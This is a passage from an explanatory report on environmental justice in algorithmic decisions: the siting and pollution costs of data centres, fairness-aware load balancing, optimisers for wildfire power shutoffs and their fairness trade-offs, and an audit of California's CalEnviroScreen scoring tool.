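This seems to contradict *Redlining in the Age of AI*, but one study compared tracts within the same state after controlling for income, while the other compared unadjusted national averages. Controlling for income may widen the racial gap, because data centres have tended to go to richer tracts, while majority-Black and majority-Hispanic tracts are poorer on average.

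Companies such as Meta and Google build huge "hyperscale" sites, mostly in white rural communities, but smaller data centres that also serve as network hubs probably account for much of the racial gap. As with hazardous waste, the method of counting may also affect the result, since Hampton and Nost drew circles around each site and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used census tracts.

### Who gets a hearing

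Zoned Out, a tool that Harvard researchers released in 2026, concerns whether residents get a say before construction starts. ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) reports its main figures. Communities that had a public hearing were nearly 80% white on average, while those without one were roughly 60% people of colour. Where there was a hearing, communities blocked the data centre 66% of the time. Where there was none, officials approved it 80% of the time. (The article also says that majority-Black communities are more than twice as likely to host a data centre, but that figure appears to come from *Redlining in the Age of AI*.)

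These figures measure race, not poverty, and they don't prove that hearings stop projects. Officials may be more likely to hold a hearing where residents have already organised, so their opposition could explain both the hearing and the refusal. Zoning could explain part of the racial gap. Building on farmland often requires rezoning, which usually means a hearing, but building on land already zoned for industry may not require one. Much of that industrial land is beside minority neighbourhoods, for the same historical reasons that shaped where hazardous waste sites were placed.

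In Augusta, Georgia, officials first authorised a $2bn data centre in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who bought a house ten minutes' walk away, says she would never have done so had she known about it. Two thirds of the people who have since moved into her housing development are Black. A count of people living near the site today would therefore include many who arrived after officials had chosen it.

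*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a report by the consultancy Carbon Direct, estimates that opposition has blocked, delayed or forced the withdrawal of more than $170bn in announced projects since January 2024. It describes the communities that win as close to the national average rather than as wealthy suburbs, which suggests that communities need not be rich to refuse a data centre. However, the more than 40 places that voted on data centres in November 2026 were, on average, over 83% white and less than 5% Black.

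As with hazardous waste, software that chose sites for data centres and factored in the cost of delay would favour places where projects go ahead without a hearing. According to Zoned Out's figures, those places have more people of colour.

### Turbines in Memphis

When the grid can't supply a data centre quickly enough, a company can generate power on site, usually by burning gas. The choice of site then also determines who lives next to a power plant. The best-known example is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. News reports of pollution in the city's Black and other minority communities prompted Thakur and Samantha Bradshaw to begin the *Redlining* study.

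In May 2026 opponents said that xAI was running 33 turbines illegally, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued. A photograph published with Gault's article shows turbines still standing beside one of the company's Memphis data centres on 31 July. xAI was planning more sites in and around the south of the city.

### What the pollution costs, and where it goes

Most data centres take their power from the grid, so much of the pollution they cause comes from power plants elsewhere. Han, Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of this pollution on health across the United States in *Health-Informed Computing* (2024, revised 2026), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*.

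If data centres used 5% of the electricity in one of 14 grid regions, the researchers attributed 5% of the emissions from that region's power plants to them. For backup generators, they assumed that actual emissions were 10% of what permits allow, although the figure in Virginia was about 7% in 2023. They then used COBRA, an EPA model, to estimate how the pollution spreads, how much illness and death it causes in each county, and the dollar value of that harm.

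| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 176 TWh | 325 TWh | 580 TWh |
| Deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Health cost from power plants | $6.2bn | $10.8bn | $19.3bn |
| Health cost from backup generators | $0.5bn | $0.9bn | $1.6bn |
| Total health cost | $6.7bn | $11.7bn | $20.9bn |

The 2023 total could be from $5.0bn to $8.3bn, depending on how deadly fine particles are. It is about 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel that US power plants, factories and buildings burn. These are modelled figures, not counts of people who fell ill. COBRA's baseline emissions reflect the regulations in force in May 2018, and the estimates leave out pollution from making the chips. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite a larger estimate by the economist Nicholas Muller, about $25bn for 2025, but it includes damage from greenhouse gases.

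Fine particles and the gases that form them can travel hundreds of miles. Han and colleagues estimate that pollution from backup generators in Virginia costs about $30 per household each year in Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and $47 across the border in Montgomery County, Maryland.

With power plants and the rest of the country included, the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties were in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to Virginia's data centres. West Virginia is among the poorest and whitest states, so this part of the burden may follow income more than race. The study didn't measure income or race, and a county average can't show who breathes the worst air within a county.

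Better siting could reduce the harm. In the data that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used, an extra megawatt-hour of electricity causes $3.76 of local air pollution damage in the cleanest of 13 regions and $17.06 in the dirtiest, so moving a data centre from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut its local pollution damage by nearly four fifths. They conclude that policies to nudge data centres elsewhere would do little to reduce the national total, because about 97% of the projected growth in pollution between 2024 and 2030 comes from building more capacity and only about 3% from changes in location. But the 3% reflects only the changes in location that companies already plan, so it does not show how much a policy that altered those plans could achieve.

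### Jobs, taxes and cleaner power

The industry's main reply is that data centres bring investment. Meta is building a $50bn data centre in rural Louisiana. Gault reports that community leaders there say it will create 1,000 permanent jobs, and that sales tax revenue has already risen by 2,000%, which has led to a $50,000 bonus for teachers. In a poor rural area, these benefits could easily outweigh the local harm, making the data centre the kind of bargain that some economists defend.

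However, residents who never had a hearing had little chance to bargain. Gault also reports that the sites with the largest promised benefits mostly go to white rural communities. Research cited by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues finds that data centres increase local economic activity but also raise local electricity prices. Power plants, which may be in a different state from the data centre, account for over 90% of the estimated health cost, but the tax revenue goes to the place that hosts the data centre.

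Operators also point to their purchases of wind and solar power. These purchases can cut carbon emissions, but their effect on health depends on which power plants run less. If a data centre in Virginia pays for a solar farm in Texas, people downwind of a West Virginia coal plant may breathe air that is no cleaner than before. For this reason, Han and colleagues gave no credit for such purchases. They also note that demand from data centres is already delaying the closure of coal plants in some regions.

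### Sending computing to the cheapest region

A company with data centres in several regions can answer a user's request in any of them, within limits. Geographical load balancing is software that makes this choice repeatedly, every few minutes or every hour. In its ordinary form it minimises the energy bill:

minimise (1/T) Σₜ gₜ(x), where gₜ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢₜ γᵢₜ eᵢₜ(x)

Here x is the plan for sending work to each data centre, and T is the number of time periods. For data centre i in period t, p is the price of electricity, e is the energy its servers use, and γ scales e up to include cooling and other overheads. Every request must go to a data centre that has capacity for it, is close enough, and is allowed to process it under data laws.

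Pollution and water use don't appear in this objective, so the software will send as much work as it can to a region with cheap, dirty power. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, add a penalty for the region that comes off worst:

minimise (1/T) Σₜ gₜ(x) + μ · maxᵢ Hᵢ(Cᵢ) + ν · maxᵢ Kᵢ(Wᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cᵢ | Average carbon emissions per period from the work done at data centre i |
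| Wᵢ | Average water use per period, both for cooling and for generating the electricity |
| Hᵢ, Kᵢ | Functions that turn carbon and water into local harm, so that a litre can count for more in a drought |
| maxᵢ | The largest value at any data centre |
| μ, ν | How much the operator cares about the worst carbon burden and the worst water burden |

If both weights are zero, this is the ordinary objective. The penalty applies only to the maximum, so it falls only when the burden at the worst-off data centre falls. Computer scientists call this a min-max objective because it minimises a maximum.

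Suppose electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour in region A and $60 in region B, and each megawatt-hour causes 0.8 tons of pollution in A and 0.2 tons in B. The company has 100 megawatt-hours of work to place, and its penalty is $50 for each ton of pollution in whichever region gets more of it.

| Work sent to A | Energy bill | Pollution in A | Pollution in B | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
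| 100 MWh | $4,000 | 80 tons | 0 tons | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 50 MWh | $5,000 | 40 tons | 10 tons | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 20 MWh | $5,600 | 16 tons | 16 tons | $800 | $6,400 |
| None | $6,000 | 0 tons | 20 tons | $1,000 | $7,000 |

Without the penalty, all the computing goes to A. The penalty changes the best plan so that only 20 megawatt-hours go there, which raises the energy bill by 40% and cuts the worst-off region's pollution from 80 tons to 16. Any penalty above $25 a ton gives the same plan, and a lower one changes nothing. Total pollution under this plan is 32 tons. Sending all the work to B would cut the total to 20 tons, but all of it would be in B, which is more than the 16 tons the worst-off region gets under the plan.

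The software has to assign work before the penalty can be calculated, because the worst burden depends on the whole period. Li and colleagues therefore give each data centre a running surcharge for carbon and another for water. If a site's footprint exceeds its target in one interval, its surcharge goes up, which makes the software less likely to send work there in the next. They prove that the resulting cost stays within a fixed amount of the cost of the best plan made with perfect knowledge of the future.

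### What the simulation found

Li and colleagues simulated ten data centres, four in the United States, four in Europe and two in Asia, over 18 days in 2022. They used hourly electricity prices and a record of the power drawn by servers running BLOOM, a large language model. They scaled up this record and spread it across the ten locations. Each site had 500 servers and a capacity of one megawatt, small compared with the average of around 100 megawatts for US data centres opening between 2024 and 2030. They generated some of the data for Europe and Asia from US figures.

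| Rule for sending work | Energy cost per site | Carbon, average site | Carbon, worst site | Water, average site | Water, worst site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest energy | $29,170 | 118 tons | 205 tons | 1,525 m³ | 2,608 m³ |
| Lowest total carbon | $47,708 | 91 tons | 167 tons | 1,396 m³ | 2,672 m³ |
| Nearest data centre | $47,038 | 112 tons | 143 tons | 1,447 m³ | 2,091 m³ |
| Equity-aware | $37,643 | 106 tons | 139 tons | 1,449 m³ | 1,928 m³ |

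Compared with minimising energy costs alone, the equity-aware rule cut the worst site's carbon by 32% and its water use by 26%, but raised energy costs by 29%. That increase is an example of the price of fairness, the performance an optimiser gives up to meet a fairness condition. With perfect foresight, the extra cost would have been 24% and the gains larger. Li and colleagues got similar results when they restricted traffic between continents and when they extended the workload to 180 days.

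The equity-aware rule was 20% cheaper than sending each request to the nearest data centre, which the paper describes as a common default. It improved the worst site's carbon by only 3% and its water use by 8%. How much the fairer rule costs or saves therefore depends heavily on how the company assigned requests before, and the simulation doesn't show that any company was sending work wherever energy was cheapest.

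Minimising total carbon gave the lowest average emissions in the table, but its worst site emitted more carbon and used far more water than the worst site under the nearest-data-centre rule. A company could therefore meet a climate target while concentrating the environmental burden in some places. For similar reasons, *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* (Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues, 2024) argues that operators should prioritise environmental equity when they manage AI systems.

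### Whether a region is the right unit

The worst-off region may not contain the poorest people. In the two-region example, suppose the people downwind in A are well off, while the power plant in B is beside a poor town. The town gets no pollution under the ordinary objective, but 16 tons with the equity penalty. The software would record an improvement because the maximum has fallen from 80 to 16, even though the poorest people in the example are worse off.

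The functions H and K offer a partial remedy. If the company counted each ton in B as four, the best plan would send 50 megawatt-hours to each region, and the town would get 10 tons instead of 16. Someone would have to choose that weight, and Li and colleagues counted every ton and every litre equally in their simulation. They also left out income and race, so their results concern equity between places, not between income or racial groups.

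Another difficulty is that the penalty depends on where the data centre is, not where the pollution occurs. It would count a Virginia data centre's pollution as Virginia's burden even if the electricity came from West Virginia. Li and colleagues also use carbon emissions as an indicator of local air pollution, but later work by Han and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, calls this into question. It found only a weak link between the carbon and health effects of electricity across US grid regions. Across 13 data centre locations belonging to one large technology company, those with lower carbon emissions tended to have slightly higher health costs.

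Han and colleagues therefore simulated adding the health cost to the price of each unit of electricity at the 13 locations. Each site could use up to 1.5 times as much energy as it had in 2023.

| Rule for sending work | Electricity bill | Health cost | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's actual pattern in 2023 | $757m | $393m | 6.60m tons |
| Cheapest electricity | $715m | $416m | 6.67m tons |
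| Lowest carbon | $766m | $404m | 6.12m tons |
| Lowest electricity and health cost combined | $734m | $292m | 6.51m tons |

Minimising electricity costs alone would have saved the company money but raised the health cost by about 6%. Including health in the objective would have cost $19m more than minimising electricity costs alone and prevented about $124m of harm, and the company's bill would still have been lower than it actually was. Han and colleagues call the figures illustrative because the health costs are uncertain and count only deaths.

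This is a much better trade-off than the equity penalty seemed to offer, but the software is solving a different problem. It minimises total harm, which is lower where fewer people live downwind. It could therefore send more work to a coal plant beside a small, poor town and still reduce the national health cost. To protect the town as well, the software would need a limit or an extra weight on harm to its residents. It would also need data on who they are, and COBRA's results are no more detailed than county level.

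## Power cuts planned to prevent wildfires

Utilities in fire-prone parts of the United States switch off some power lines in advance when the weather is dry and windy, because a damaged line can then start a fire that spreads too fast to control. They call this a public safety power shutoff. Choosing whose power to cut is a more direct decision about who is affected than moving computing between regions, which changes who breathes the pollution from power plants.

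Power equipment failures cause less than 10% of reported wildfire ignitions in California but started nine of the state's twenty most destructive fires, according to Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*. Planned shutoffs are spreading to other states. Idaho Power and Xcel Energy in Colorado each used them for the first time in 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026).

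A shutoff meant to prevent a wildfire can create other dangers, because people may lose the use of medical equipment and cooling, and their food may spoil. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* examined California between 2013 and 2019. On days with severe shutoffs, more people went to hospital with breathing problems, but visits for heart and psychiatric problems did not increase.

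Utilities have typically switched off every line whose fire risk passes a set threshold. Researchers have proposed using an optimiser instead, which would choose lines across the whole grid to reduce the most fire risk for the least lost power. In a simulation on a large synthetic grid, *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data* (2024) found that this drastically reduced the power lost at a similar level of fire risk. But the optimiser sometimes left dangerous lines on to avoid outages further away, so people living beside those lines would bear a fire risk for the benefit of customers elsewhere.

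### How an optimiser picks the lines

Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, give a simple version of the problem:

minimise α · (Σ s) / D + (1 − α) · (Σ r z) / R

The first half measures outages. In it, s is the unmet demand (load shed) at each location in each hour, and D is the total demand. The second half measures fire risk. Each line has a risk r, and z is 1 if the line stays on and 0 if it is off. R is the total risk with every line on. The operator chooses α between 0 and 1, and a higher α puts more weight on avoiding outages.

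The main constraints are physical. The power arriving at each location must equal the power used there plus the power sent onward. Generators and lines can't exceed their capacity, and a line that is off carries no power. Switching off a line doesn't always cause a blackout, because power may reach a town by another route, but a town at the end of a single line has no other route.

Greenough and colleagues instead cap the total fire risk and then minimise cost. That cost includes a price, known as the value of lost load, for each megawatt-hour that customers don't receive.

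### Why the same places go dark

Suppose a utility faces ten windy days in a row. Two of its lines are equally dangerous, and it must switch off one of them each day. The first is the only line to Ridge, a town that uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. The second helps to supply Valley, which uses 600 MWh a day and would lose a quarter of that, or 150 MWh, if the line were off.

Cutting off Ridge loses less power, so an optimiser that minimises total lost load will cut it off on the first day. The formula doesn't include earlier outages, so the calculation is the same every morning and Ridge goes without power for all ten days.

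The plan cuts power to Ridge because it is small and has one line, whatever its residents earn. Income can affect the plan once the utility puts a price on outages. Greenough and colleagues' model allows a different price at each location, but they set it at $5,000 per MWh everywhere. At that price, a day's outage costs $500,000 in Ridge and $750,000 in Valley, so the plan doesn't change.

Suppose the prices reflect what customers would pay to avoid an outage, and Ridge's customers are rich enough to push its price up to $10,000. A day's outage there costs $1m, so the utility switches off Valley's line every day instead, although this loses 50% more power. Pricing outages by lost economic output, like pricing deaths by lost earnings, would favour richer areas wherever a megawatt-hour supports more output in a business district than in a poor suburb.

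A flat price per megawatt-hour also favours households that use more electricity. If the homes on one street use twice as much as those on another, an hour's outage on the first street counts twice as much, even though the same number of people lose power. Richer households tend to use more electricity, so minimising lost megawatt-hours gives them some extra protection.

Giving extra weight to vulnerable people can also expose them to more power cuts. Greenough and colleagues tested a model that multiplies the fire risk of each line by the social vulnerability of the neighbourhoods it crosses. This makes the optimiser more likely to switch off lines that run through vulnerable neighbourhoods, so residents are safer from fire but more likely to lose power if they depend on those lines.

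### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the price of fairness as a share of the largest possible total benefit:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair plan) / largest possible total

If the benefit is power delivered, the example gives these results over ten days:

| Plan | Days off, Ridge's line | Days off, Valley's line | Ridge's demand met | Valley's demand met | Power delivered | Price of fairness |
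|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total loss | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 6,000 MWh | 0% |
| Rotation | 5 | 5 | 50% | 87.5% | 5,750 MWh | 4.2% |
| Protecting the worst-off | 2 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 5,600 MWh | 6.7% |

Rotation shuts off each line for the same number of days, but Ridge still does much worse because it has no power at all when its line is off. The last plan maximises the lower of the two percentages. Engineers call this max-min fairness, and it follows the same logic as the penalty on the worst-off region in the data-centre simulations.

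The size of the loss depends on whether it is measured against the power delivered or the power cut. Protecting the worst-off reduces the power delivered by 6.7%, but it increases the power lost by 40%, from 1,000 MWh to 1,400 MWh. Both figures are correct, so a utility that opposed the plan could quote the 40% increase, while a campaigner for it could quote the 6.7% reduction.

### Fairness rules in simulation

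All the studies that test such rules are simulations on model grids. Kody and colleagues used a test grid with 73 locations and 120 lines, placed on the map of southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. They combined it with real fire forecasts and Californian demand patterns for ten days in June 2021. For each day, their program solved the problem first without a fairness term and then with one, keeping fire risk in the second solution within 5% of that in the first.

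The three fairness terms tested all used a running record of past outages. The first minimised the largest cumulative outage at any location. The second penalised cutting off a location more heavily the more power it had already lost. The third minimised the gap between the largest and smallest cumulative outages across locations.

With no fairness term, 13.7% of demand went unmet and the shutoffs removed 92.8% of the fire risk. In the study's highlighted example, penalising repeated outages spread the losses much more evenly, but unmet demand rose to 14.7%. The share of fire risk removed fell to 92.5%, so the remaining risk grew by about 4%. The study doesn't show who lives near the lines that stayed on.

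Minimising the range worked very badly in one run, leaving 43.7% of demand unmet. Kody and colleagues suspect that the program cut off places it could have supplied, because this brought their losses closer to those of the worst-hit places. That run also put far more weight on fairness than the run with the repeat penalty, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Minimising the range worked better when total losses were given more weight.

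Other rules that only compare places with each other have the same weakness. *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2024) proposes capping each area's share of all lost load, for example at 20%. A utility could comply by restoring power to the worst-hit area, or by cutting off more people elsewhere. Max-min fairness is safer because cutting off someone who is better off helps the worst-off person only if it frees up power for them.

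Kody and colleagues measured fairness between places, not between income or racial groups. In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (2024, revised 2025), Pollack, Piansky and colleagues added census data to a synthetic grid that resembles the one in Texas. They simulated shutoffs over five days in June 2021, then gave the optimiser $1bn to bury dangerous lines at $7m a mile. One version minimised total lost load. A min-max version minimised the percentage of load lost by the group that fared worst, with groups defined mainly by race.

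| Share of demand unmet | No lines buried | $1bn, least total loss | $1bn, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.22% | 0.33% | 0.49% |
| Low-income residents | 0.92% | 0.33% | 0.45% |
| White residents | 1.12% | 0.29% | 0.49% |
| Black residents | 0.39% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Indigenous residents | 2.52% | 0.97% | 0.75% |

Minimising total loss did not harm low-income residents more than others. Before any lines were buried, they lost less power than average, while Indigenous residents lost about twice the average. The outages were concentrated in the north and west of the state, where fire risk was high. The min-max rule helped Indigenous residents but increased losses for low-income residents, who were not the group it was protecting. These figures assume that an outage affects every group at a location in proportion to its population there, so they can't show differences between neighbours.

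Pollack and colleagues also tested the Biden administration's Justice40 goal, under which 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments should go to disadvantaged areas. They tried four versions, using two official indexes of disadvantage. Three versions left Indigenous residents with more unmet demand than minimising total loss did, and the fourth reduced it only from 0.97% to 0.88%. The indexes rate whole census tracts, and Indigenous people made up less than 5% of residents in every tract, so their poverty barely affected the ratings.

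*Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, examines a similar problem, repairs after a disaster. It simulated 24 hours of repairs on a grid with 33 locations. The cheapest plan left one isolated area without power for 17 hours. Max-min fairness reduced this to 10 hours by sending crews to that area's supply line earlier, but raised the total cost of the restoration by 52%. Fairness of this kind can be expensive because reconnecting an area is all or nothing. Dividing scarce power differently among places that are already connected costs less, and the optimiser could sometimes do it without changing the repair schedule.

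On a common measure, the price of fairness varies enormously:

| Study | Fairness rule | Fall in power delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Kody and colleagues | Penalty for repeated outages | 1.2% |
| Kody and colleagues | Smallest range, heavily weighted | 35% |
| Pollack and colleagues | Min-max across groups | 0.2% |
| Mao and colleagues | Max-min across locations | 5.8% |

Pollack and colleagues' figure is very small because so little demand went unmet in the first place. The same rule increased the power lost by 48%.

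Increasing the emphasis on fairness does not always reduce the total power delivered. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, treat fairness as a constraint with an adjustable level between 0 and 1. They prove that the best achievable total can never rise as the level goes up, since each increase only rules out options. Mao and colleagues changed the objective instead, so this proof does not apply to their results. They found that a moderate emphasis on fairness reduced the power delivered by 9.7%, more than full max-min fairness did. Their objective compared the percentage of demand met at each location, so helping a small user counted as much as helping a large one. When they gave every location the same demand, this effect disappeared.

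Computing time is becoming a weaker reason to leave fairness out of decisions about whose power to cut. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) trained a system that accounts for fairness and makes these decisions in milliseconds, fast enough for emergencies in which demand suddenly exceeds supply.

### Who lost power in real events

In the real power cuts that researchers have studied, utilities' own rules and grid layouts, rather than an AI objective, largely determined who lost power. The evidence is mixed on whether poorer people lost power more often.

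*Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* refers to documented disparate effects of planned shutoffs on low-income households and medically vulnerable people. That could mean that they lose power more often or that the same outage hurts them more. A threshold rule cuts power to people who depend on lines through dry, windy country. Fire risk can make housing there cheaper, as Pollack and colleagues note, but California's fire-prone hills also contain some very expensive suburbs.

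A winter storm, not wildfire risk, led to the Texas outages of February 2021. The storm disabled power plants while demand for heating surged, and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut demand to prevent a total collapse. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* examined Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and identified 106 of its 786 census tracts as badly affected. Median household income was $40,853 in those tracts, compared with $56,429 in the county. The median Black share of the population was 20%, compared with 12%, and the Hispanic share was 44%, compared with 38%. The study inferred outages from unusually low activity, which could also mean that residents had left or businesses had closed.

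Work on the same storm by Shah and others (2023), cited by Pollack and colleagues, found that areas with more minority residents were more likely to lose power at every income level, while income itself made little difference. This is compatible with the Harris County figures, which compare incomes without accounting for race. Because Black and Hispanic residents are poorer on average, those figures would show an income gap even if only race mattered.

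The way utilities cut power in Texas helps to explain how such gaps can arise unintentionally. They switched off whole circuits, each of which can serve thousands of homes, but tried to spare those with hospitals, water plants and other critical facilities. Homes on the spared circuits kept their power too. The shortage was so severe that utilities had few other circuits among which to rotate the outages, and some neighbourhoods stayed dark for days. Sparing circuits in this way would hurt poorer residents wherever critical facilities are concentrated in richer districts.

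An optimiser would have faced the same limits. If it had to keep every hospital's circuit on, it could share the remaining power more fairly among the other circuits, but it couldn't cut off the homes around a hospital to help anyone else. To cut off those homes separately, the utility would need to install switches that divide its circuits into smaller sections.

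## The audit of California's CalEnviroScreen

California publishes the formula and the data for CalEnviroScreen, the tool it uses to identify disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Organisations that rank people or places by computer usually keep at least one of these private, so outsiders have only partial information for working out who gains and who loses. Because California publishes both, a team of researchers was able to rebuild the tool, change its parts and see which neighbourhoods would gain or lose money.

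CalEnviroScreen is a simple algorithm that California uses as its main tool for deciding which communities count as disadvantaged. Those communities qualify for a share of carbon-market revenue set aside for them, so the algorithm allocates money rather than pollution. State officials wrote its formula, so unlike the health-care score it was not learned from data, and it does not minimise anything.

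### From 23 indicators to one score

The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), a state agency, released the first version of CalEnviroScreen in 2013 and the fifth in July 2026. The current version scores about 9,100 census tracts. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) describes its 23 indicators and works through the score of one tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno.

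| Component | Indicators | Parlier tract's average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk, diesel exhaust, drinking water, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | Clean-up sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, polluted waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
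| Socioeconomic factors | Education, housing costs, limited English, poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

The indicators come in different units, so the tool first turns each one into a percentile. A tract at the 95th percentile for pesticides has a higher value than 95% of the tracts it is ranked against. The tool then averages the percentiles within each component and combines the averages:

pollution burden = (exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) / 1.5

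population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) / 2

Environmental effects get half weight because a waste site shows that pollutants are present, but not that residents are exposed to them. The Parlier tract scores 56.7 for pollution and 84.9 for population. The tool divides each score by the highest in the state and multiplies by 10, which gives 6.88 and 8.78. Their product, 60.4 out of a possible 100, puts the tract in the top 5%.

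August and colleagues defend multiplication by arguing that poverty and illness amplify the harm from pollution. In one study they cite, the link between fine particles and heart disease in older women was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. They prefer percentiles because most people understand them and because ranking tracts requires less confidence in the data than measuring the exact differences between tracts.

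The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) designates the top quarter of tracts as disadvantaged communities, according to its *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026). CalMatters (2026) reports that these communities have received at least $7.2bn since 2015. The law requires CalEPA to consider geography, health, hazards and socioeconomic conditions, but leaves it "broad discretion" over the details, according to a preliminary CalEPA document (2026).

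The first version of the formula also counted the share of nonwhite and Latino residents, but later versions dropped it, according to *Retooling CalEnviroScreen*.

### Rebuilding the tool

Huynh, Chin and colleagues audited CalEnviroScreen 4.0, which used 21 indicators and covered 8,035 census tracts, in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2024 as *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*.

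The team first wrote its own copy of the tool from the state's documentation. The copy matched every official designation and agreed with the official scores to eight decimal places. Without this check, a critic could have blamed any later differences on mistakes in the copy.

They then changed three things that the state could reasonably have done differently. First, they replaced percentiles with z-scores, a common alternative that measures a tract's distance from the average in standard deviations. Across the indicators, the typical gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles was 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th was 2.6. Percentiles treat these two gaps as nearly equal, so extreme pollution adds little extra to a tract's score. Switching to z-scores changed the designation of 5.3% of tracts.

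The second was multiplying the pollution score by the population score. A tract that scored 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population missed the cut-off with a product of 39.56, while a tract with 6.5 and 6.1 qualified with 39.65. Averaging the scores would rank the first tract higher, with 6.75 against 6.3. The state's argument about amplified harm supports multiplying, but it does not establish that harm grows in exact proportion to both scores.

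The third was the choice of health measures. The state used emergency visits for asthma and heart attacks, along with low birth weight. Huynh and colleagues tried adding survey data on these and other conditions, including cancer and kidney disease.

Across all the combinations tested, 16.1% of tracts, or about 1,300, changed designation at least once. Nobody has a correct list to compare with, so this is not the share of tracts the state misclassified, and any one alternative might change fewer. A tract at the 75th percentile, where the cut-off falls, could move up or down the rankings within an estimated range of 44 percentile points, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The tool is therefore much better at identifying the worst-off tracts than at deciding which ones just qualify.

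### What a designation is worth

Huynh and colleagues estimated the financial effect with a regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden jump at a cut-off. A tract at the 76th percentile is probably much like one at the 74th, but only the first qualifies for the designation. If funding jumps at the 75th percentile, the designation is the likely cause.

The researchers found that designation raised a tract's funding by 104%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 145%. Over four years, this came to $2.08bn across 2,007 tracts, or about $1m each. The estimate uses version 3.0 scores and spending from 2017 to 2021, because too little money had yet been allocated using version 4.0. The evidence is strongest for tracts near the cut-off, and the total assumes that the other tracts benefited in the same proportion. Some spending records named only a legislative district, so the researchers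 had to assign that money to tracts. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and they think the estimate is too low because it leaves out much private funding.

### Who gains from each choice

To see which groups would gain, the team built one alternative that used z-scores, averaged the two halves and added the extra health measures. It tended to designate tracts with more people of colour living in poverty, but fewer people of colour overall. An auditor who looked only at race would consider this a loss, while one who also looked at poverty might consider it an improvement.

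Adding cancer and kidney disease would remove the designation from some tracts with large Black populations, even though cancer also affects Black people disproportionately. This is because each new measure reduces the share of the average that comes from low birth weight, which affects Black infants even more disproportionately. Version 5.0 added diabetes, which similarly cut low birth weight's share of its component from a third to a quarter. The study did not test adding diabetes, so its results can't show who gained from that change.

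Counting emergency room visits for asthma can also miss lung disease among immigrants. Some come from countries where asthma is less common, or use emergency rooms less, but still have other lung diseases. When Huynh and colleagues measured lung health with survey estimates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more tracts with at least 30% foreign-born residents qualified.

Equal weights also don't give the indicators equal influence. The researchers tested how well each one alone predicted designation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Education scored 0.91, pesticide use 0.52 and polluted waters 0.53. Education is closely correlated with many other indicators, so a tract that does badly on it usually does badly on several. A farming community whose main problem is pesticides is less likely to be designated.

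The researchers also tested whether someone could rig the tool. They had an optimiser choose the weights, the health measures and the method of combining them to favour one political party's districts. For the party with fewer designated tracts, the optimiser could raise the number by 39% or reduce it by 34%. The test shows that manipulation is possible but doesn't show that anyone has tried it.

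### Remedies and the state's response

As their main remedy, Huynh and colleagues propose designating any tract that qualifies under at least one of several reasonable models. CalEPA did something similar in 2022 when it kept tracts that had qualified under the previous version, which cut the tool's sensitivity by 40.7%. Adding the researchers' alternative as a third model would raise the reduction to 71% and increase the number of designated tracts by about 10%. If total funding stayed the same, each tract would get about 9% less on average. The researchers also suggest tiered funding, lotteries weighted by score and uncertainty, and an outside committee of experts and community leaders.

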